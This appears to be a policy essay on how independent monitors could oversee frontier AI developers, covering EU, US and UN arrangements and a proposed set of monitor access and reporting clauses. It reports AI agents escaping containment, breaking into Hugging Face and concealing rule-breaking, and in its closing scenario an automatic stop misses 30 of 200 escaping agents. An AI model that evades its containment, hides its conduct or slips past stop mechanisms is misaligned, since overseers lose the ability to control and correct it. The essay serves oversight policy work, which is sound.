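The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. The AI Office is already using them, and in November it briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions. The EU has postponed some other parts of the Act. For example, a duty on some organisations to assess how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights now applies from December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

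The panel had some influence on one of these actions, apparently without issuing a qualified alert. It held a special meeting on 9 October with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission did not mention any qualified alert in its account of the panel's work, published on 25 November.

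The AI Office asked the companies about every time a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. These questions covered much more than OpenAI had let METR's investigators examine in August. OpenAI could decline the investigators' requests without breaking any law, but it risks a fine if it gives the Commission false or incomplete answers.

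The AI Office would probably have asked its questions even without the panel. The break-ins had been in the news for months, and the Commission would have looked weak if it had ignored them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the case as the first test of the Commission's powers. The panel helped officials ask better questions. The Commission has described those questions but not the companies' answers, so the public can't yet see whether the questions changed what the companies do.

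Even with legal powers, the AI Office may struggle to check what a developer tells it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the Act's most demanding rules rely on what companies say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those statements, and to use all its powers if companies' answers are inadequate. The AI Office has since asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. Developers would find it harder to shut out evaluators backed by the Act than those who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement.

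### The White House Accord

The United States has put more emphasis on auditors that the companies hire themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The White House now lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed.

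The companies promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and oversight by their boards. The accord did not originally include any dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed the following deadlines with the government's AI task force, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
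| End of December 2026 | Set up a staff team that checks whether its models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

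A company that misses a deadline faces no set penalty, because the accord is voluntary. The company might still worry about provoking stricter rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. But this threat is weaker than the one aircraft manufacturers face from the FAA, because AI developers can't be sure that binding rules will ever exist.

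The companies must hire an auditor by the December deadline, but Stan points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The published deadlines also don't specify what the auditors can see, whether they can publish their findings, or what happens if they find a serious problem. OpenAI says its embedded assessors are part of how it meets the accord, so it may argue that it had kept much of this promise before the deadline existed.

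The deadlines make these promises easier to check than the vague ones the White House collected in 2023. From 1 January, a journalist or member of Congress can ask each company to name its auditor. A company that can't may face no immediate consequence beyond embarrassment.

### The UN's panel on AI

The UN's panel is further from enforcement power than the EU's. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts, in August 2025 to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and it has no right to inspect a developer's models or records.

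On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, about the attack on Hugging Face. The panel warned that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control AI agents. It said that developers had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. The panel presumably had to rely on what OpenAI, METR and others had disclosed.

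The panel released the brief as world leaders gathered in New York, giving diplomats a scientific account of the incident that didn't come from a developer or a rival government. That week, the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council that governments should license the most advanced AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. He was presumably speaking for himself, since the panel is limited in what it can recommend. There is no sign yet that a developer has changed anything because of the brief.

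A UN special rapporteur on AI could do things the panel can't, such as writing to a developer about a particular incident or asking to visit its offices. The Human Rights Council could create the post by resolution, as it does for other subjects. But governments have recently focused on other proposals. Finland and Norway, supported by 20 other countries and the EU, want an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

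The US government opposes international regulation of AI, and most of the leading developers are American. Unless that changes, a new international monitor would probably have to negotiate access with each company, much as AISI and METR do now.

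## The access, reporting rights and public pressure an AI safety monitor would need

Outsiders now get access to Anthropic and OpenAI on terms that vary by contract, and no contract yet deals with all the problems that other monitors have had. A fuller mandate, written as an agreement between a developer and a monitor without enforcement power, might have eighteen clauses. Each clause would require the developer to give something up, so a monitor that can't get the full version needs to know how much it can concede.

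Two recent proposals are especially useful for drafting such an agreement. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At the first level, the auditor works for a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company's staff say. At the second, the auditor spends months collecting direct evidence, and could catch carelessness or selectively chosen test results but not sophisticated fraud. They estimate, very roughly, that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. They recommend that the leading developers aim for the second level in the near term. The top two levels, which aim to catch deliberate concealment, could cost several million dollars a year, and in January 2026 nobody was ready to carry them out.

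*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a developer should see whatever the company's own risk assessors or senior safety researchers can see. It also proposes that a developer that refuses a request should give the evaluator a specific reason.

### Access to models, records and staff

The monitor would need to be able to test every model the developer runs, including those used only by the developer's staff. According to The Decoder, the models that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased research prototype, which a monitor limited to finished products would not have seen. The developer would have to supply computing power and an engineer's time, and outsiders would learn what it is building. The monitor should accept no less than a few days each quarter with the most capable internal model and a signed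 statement that the developer has no stronger one.

The developer could also give the monitor a version of its model that behaves better than the one the public uses. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only during emissions tests. The monitor should therefore check that the model it tested is the one people use.

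*2. The monitor can search all records of training, tests and incidents, and the developer keeps those records for an agreed period.* Without this clause, the developer chooses which evidence the monitor sees. Storing the records costs money, and the developer's lawyers may worry more about what a court could later demand. A weaker version would give the monitor a complete index of the records and let it draw a random sample. If agents misbehaved in 1% of their runs, a random sample of 300 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one bad run. But it would almost certainly miss incidents as rare as the four Anthropic found among 481 million transcripts, so sampling is a poor substitute for searching all the records.

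*3. The monitor can read internal messages about safety.* Messages show who raised a warning and what managers did about it, which a polished report may leave out. Brundage and colleagues reserve continuous access to such messages for their third level. That seems too cautious, because an evaluator can read a message channel without new technology. The main risk is that staff may write less frankly or move awkward conversations to their phones. At a minimum, the monitor could search the main safety channels on the developer's premises, using its own search terms, while the developer excludes personal matters.

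*4. The monitor can talk to any employee in private, and the developer promises not to punish anyone for it.* UN experts ask for the same terms before they visit a prison. Managers would lose control over what outsiders hear, and some of it will be wrong. If the developer insists on a list of approved staff, the monitor should at least choose the names from a full staff directory, so managers can't leave out someone who knows about a problem.

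*5. The developer answers a request for records or a meeting within two working days.* The short deadline leaves less time to tidy up the evidence or rehearse an answer. Urgent requests also interrupt people's work, so the developer might reasonably limit them. Even four a year would be useful if the monitor could choose when to make them.

*6. The monitor chooses its own questions.* The obvious reason for this clause is that OpenAI excluded training from the summer's investigation. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to change the scope midway, since an important problem may emerge only then. But the developer can't predict how much staff time such an inquiry will take. A reasonable compromise would be to agree on most of the questions in advance, leave the monitor a fifth of its time for others, and let it publish any question the developer ruled out.

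Developers will object, with reason, that this access could leak trade secrets or information that helps someone build a weapon. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive to small groups (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). But METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they systematically probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a monitor with the secrets of several developers would be a much more attractive target.

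The best way to protect a developer's secrets is to have evaluators work on the developer's computers in its offices and take away only notes that the developer has checked for sensitive details. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting the evaluators and keeping them away from work unrelated to the assessment. If the monitor examines several developers, it can use a separate team for each. These precautions would slow the assessment, but companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers.

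### What the law does for employees who speak up

A promise not to punish staff for talking to a monitor protects them better if a court will enforce it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some AI employees enforceable protection against retaliation, but it is unclear whether this covers talking to a monitor.

California's AI whistleblower law, in the text published by FindLaw, bars a developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. A private evaluator such as METR isn't on that list. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower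 law* puts the threshold for such a risk at 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who knows only that nobody has tested a safeguard would struggle to show a danger on that scale.

Under California's SB 53, only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents count as covered employees. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other employees are protected when they report a breach of SB 53, but not when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The Act also covers only people with employment contracts under Californian law. Early drafts included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Legislators also removed a reference to third-party audits before the governor signed the bill.

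SB 53's internal reporting channel may be more useful to a monitor. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that covered employees can use the channel to report concerns anonymously. The company must update employees who report every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter. A monitor that could read those summaries would learn which concerns staff had raised without having to find out who raised them.

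European law protects more people. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It applies to contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though some member states may be slow to put this into practice, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. People who work with an AI developer can also report it securely to the AI Office, which should tell them within three months what it is doing about the report, or within six in exceptional cases.

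Neither law clearly covers a private conversation with an outside evaluator, so the monitor's mandate must cover it. The developer should waive its confidentiality rules for these conversations and let someone outside the company hear any complaint of retaliation. The waiver would be useful even without the outside hearing. One of the researchers OpenAI fired in October says that talking to METR was his job, and a written waiver would have made it easier to establish whether he was right.

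In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch say research shows that companies improve their own reporting policies when regulators take whistleblowers seriously. If that holds for AI, California's Attorney General could make internal channels work better without bringing many cases.

### Reporting what the monitor finds

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies were worried about trade secrets. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, while OpenAI defended cuts made to protect confidential information.

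*7. The developer can have only trade secrets, personal data and details that would help someone cause harm removed, and must ask within ten working days.* After that, the monitor can publish. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose a narrow right of redaction that a developer can't use just because a finding is unfavourable. The deadline matters because a company without a veto might still delay a report until nobody cares. A 30-day deadline would be tolerable, and the monitor should wait longer if publication would reveal a security flaw that the developer is still fixing.

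*8. An outside arbiter settles disputes about redactions within a week.* An arbiter who had seen the evidence could have told readers whether Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report were made for safety or commercial reasons. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for such disputes until a standards body can take over. The developer would have to trust one more person with its secrets. If the developer won't let the arbiter overrule it, the arbiter could review the redactions after publication and announce what share were justified.

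*9. The monitor states in every report whether the developer removed anything and whether the removal affects the conclusions.* METR already does this so that readers don't mistake a partial report for a complete one. The requirement puts almost no burden on the developer, and a monitor should not accept a weaker version.

*10. The monitor can report an urgent danger in confidence to a named executive, and then to the board.* A quarterly report is too slow for a fault that agents could exploit immediately, and publishing the details could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government if nothing else works. Directors who have received a warning can't later say they didn't know, and the legal risk this creates for the company is a good reason to include the clause. Requiring the named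 executive to answer within a day would be a decent start. But a company could use a confidential route to keep bad news quiet, so the monitor should later publish how many warnings it sent.

*11. The developer replies to each recommendation within 30 days, and the monitor keeps a public table of what happened next.* The US Secretary of Transportation has a similar duty to reply to the NTSB. The developer can refuse a recommendation but has to give reasons. The monitor, not the developer, should decide when a recommendation is complete, and the table should record what evidence the monitor saw and whether the developer had planned the change before the monitor arrived. This adds little work for a company that intends to act, but would embarrass a company that doesn't. If the monitor has no time to check, it can publish the developer's own progress reports and label them unchecked.

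### Putting pressure on a developer that refuses

*12. The monitor publishes a list of the requests that the developer refused.* Otherwise a company with something to hide can get a clean report by withholding the evidence. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may do. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes letting auditors report "insufficient evidence" as a finding in its own right.

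When a developer refuses a request, the monitor should by default report that the developer has not shown its safeguard to work. That statement is accurate whatever the reason for the refusal. A monitor that assumes the worst will sometimes be wrong in public, because the developer may have a good security reason to refuse. If the developer considers even the subject of a request too sensitive to disclose, the monitor could publish just the number of refusals in each category.

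*13. The monitor asks every developer the same core questions.* Otherwise the most cooperative company can get the worst headlines, as OpenAI did with the UK institute's hardest hacking test. The questions might include how much of its internal AI use a company monitors, and how many agents have escaped their test environments in the past year. Developers would lose some control over how they look beside their rivals. Five questions would be enough to start, provided the monitor also names the companies that did not answer.

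*14. The full report goes to the developer's board, and a fair summary goes to anyone who can act on it.* Reporting to the board gets warnings past managers who want to release a product. Brundage and colleagues would also give some regulators the full text, and let the developer publish a summary if the auditor confirms it is fair. The EU's scientific panel could use such a summary as grounds for a qualified alert.

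Insurers, investors and large customers can also put pressure on a developer by refusing to do business with it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before they buy AI for fields such as health and defence. They also want governments to settle quickly whether insurers can exclude AI harms from their policies, because a business that had to bear those losses would have a financial reason to prefer an audited model. But they expect insurance to help mainly with ordinary operational risks, not with the more uncertain dangers of developing frontier models. A developer that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, also has no customers to put pressure on it. The board should get the full report even if the developer won't agree to a wider summary.

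A developer under this much pressure might end the arrangement. The agreement could require 90 days' notice and let the monitor publish a final report, so that leaving would at least attract attention. More seriously, the developer could replace a strict monitor with a lenient one and still say that outsiders check its work. Standard terms for all evaluators would make this harder. Evaluators have some bargaining power if they act together. In September 2026, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter that set conditions for working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

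### Keeping the monitor independent

*15. An outside body appoints the monitor for a fixed term, and the developer can't dismiss it early.* Companies that choose their own auditors tend to choose agreeable ones, which Brundage and colleagues say has happened repeatedly in other industries. They propose a nonprofit to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the body that has inspected the auditors of US-listed companies since the Enron accounting scandal. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who will audit the auditors under the White House Accord. Her company sells AI assessments, so it may benefit from strict rules about who can do them.

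The body that appoints the monitor needs protection from politicians as well as companies. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Brundage and colleagues propose letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and giving many of the seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Developers would lose the right to choose who examines them. If they keep that right, they should at least have to explain publicly why they dismissed a monitor before its term ended.

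*16. The monitor's money comes from a public or pooled fund and doesn't depend on its findings.* If the six companies that signed the White House Accord each paid $5 million a year, the $30 million would probably cover a demanding audit of all six. A second-level audit at $1 million would cost Anthropic about a millionth of its stock market value. Accountants often worry when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's income. Each of the six would supply almost 17%, but none could withhold its share to punish a bad report. Without a fund, the developer could pay for the whole term in advance.

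People who want more auditing have financial interests too. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote such audits, had raised $7.5 million from donors that included an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI developers. A monitor with similar donors should disclose them, though such funding doesn't undermine the proposals.

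*17. Evaluators wait a year before they join a developer they examined, and former employees wait a year before they examine it.* An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to soften criticism of it. The developer loses some recruits under this rule, but the monitor may lose more, since few people have the skills and many of them have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical work while someone else leads the audit, and would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company. At a minimum, a public register would list every evaluator's past jobs and investments.

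*18. The monitor has enough staff to do the work.* In early 2026, METR put one person inside Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's agents, and that person found several new vulnerabilities. But one person can't also read the training records, interview staff and check whether the developer kept last quarter's promises. A sensible minimum might be two or three full-time evaluators for each developer, about the number METR used for its November report on Anthropic. More evaluators would place more demands on the developer's engineers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) points to the difficulty of finding enough qualified auditors, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics to help fill the gap.

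Even with all four of these clauses, evaluators might soften a report to stay on good terms with the company. A fixed term and advance payment make this less tempting. The developer should also promise not to withdraw the evaluators' free use of its models because of a critical report. It would also help if a second team occasionally repeated part of an assessment from the same evidence, to check whether the first team's reports were consistently more favourable.

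### Whether only a law will do

All of this depends on developers agreeing to it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes an accord that leaves the companies to regulate themselves. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that if OpenAI won't volunteer the kind of access the NTSB gets, legislators should consider requiring it after serious incidents. In *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, Secure AI Now wants Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory.

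A monitor needs a legal right of access, because a contract can't bind a developer that refuses to sign one, and the companies most in need of a monitor may be the least willing to let one in. A law could also protect evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models can lose their access or face legal threats. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal "safe harbor" for those who act in good faith and follow good practice, as long as someone is still liable when something goes wrong.

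But an audit required by law may not test whether a developer's safeguards work. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. Its central duty, quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is that large developers must hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's own requirements, such as publishing a safety framework. A developer with an unambitious framework could pass that audit. In Congress, members of the House introduced a bill called the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives the bill's full title, which includes the words "Independent Evaluation".

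Monitors can get most of the reporting clauses by agreement with developers, without waiting for Congress. METR already has its redaction statements by agreement, and Transluce has the right to publish refusals. If developers and monitors try the other clauses now, legislators will have a better idea of which ones are worth making compulsory.

### One finding over 120 days

Suppose a developer says in its risk report that an automatic stop will shut down any agent that tries to leave its test environment. Its engineers tested the stop on one agent at a time, but staff now run agents in groups of 200, and nobody has tested the stop on a group.

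| Day | Strong terms | Weak terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | An evaluator searches the test records and finds no group tests. The developer confirms this, and an engineer says privately that the team skipped them to meet a deadline. | An evaluator reads a summary saying that the stop passed its tests, and asks for the full records. |
| 3–12 | The monitor warns the head of safety and the board in confidence. The developer limits groups to 20 agents. The monitor runs its own test, and the stop misses 30 of 200 agents. | The developer says the records are outside the agreed scope. |
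| 20–41 | The monitor sends a draft. The developer asks to remove how the 30 agents escaped and why the team skipped the test. The arbiter allows only the first cut. | The evaluator spends the rest of its six weeks on other questions. |
| 45 | The monitor publishes its report with a redaction statement. | The evaluator sends a draft that mentions the missing records. |
| 75 | The developer promises to repair the stop and test it on groups before every release. | The developer removes the sentence about the records, and the report appears without it. |
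| 120 | The monitor repeats its test, and the stop works on all 200 agents. The public table lists the repair as confirmed. | Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone has tested the stop on a group. |

Adding a redaction statement and a right to publish refusals would be easy and would greatly improve the weak terms. The evaluator could have told the public by day 75 that the developer had withheld its test records, and a customer or journalist could have asked why. The stop might still have been faulty, but readers would not have mistaken the report for evidence that it worked.

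Under the weak terms, the evaluator might also have made the developer safer without being able to prove it. An engineer who heard about the evaluator's question on day 0 could have run the missing test that afternoon, much as Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing records for METR.

Even under the strong terms, the monitor can't automatically take credit for the repair. If the developer's plans from before day 0 include a group test on day 60, the monitor brought the discovery forward by 48 days, which is still valuable because staff would have been running agents in large groups in the meantime. If the plans include no such test, the monitor has a much stronger claim to credit. It would then need to check again when the next model arrives, since the developer might skip the test to meet another deadline.
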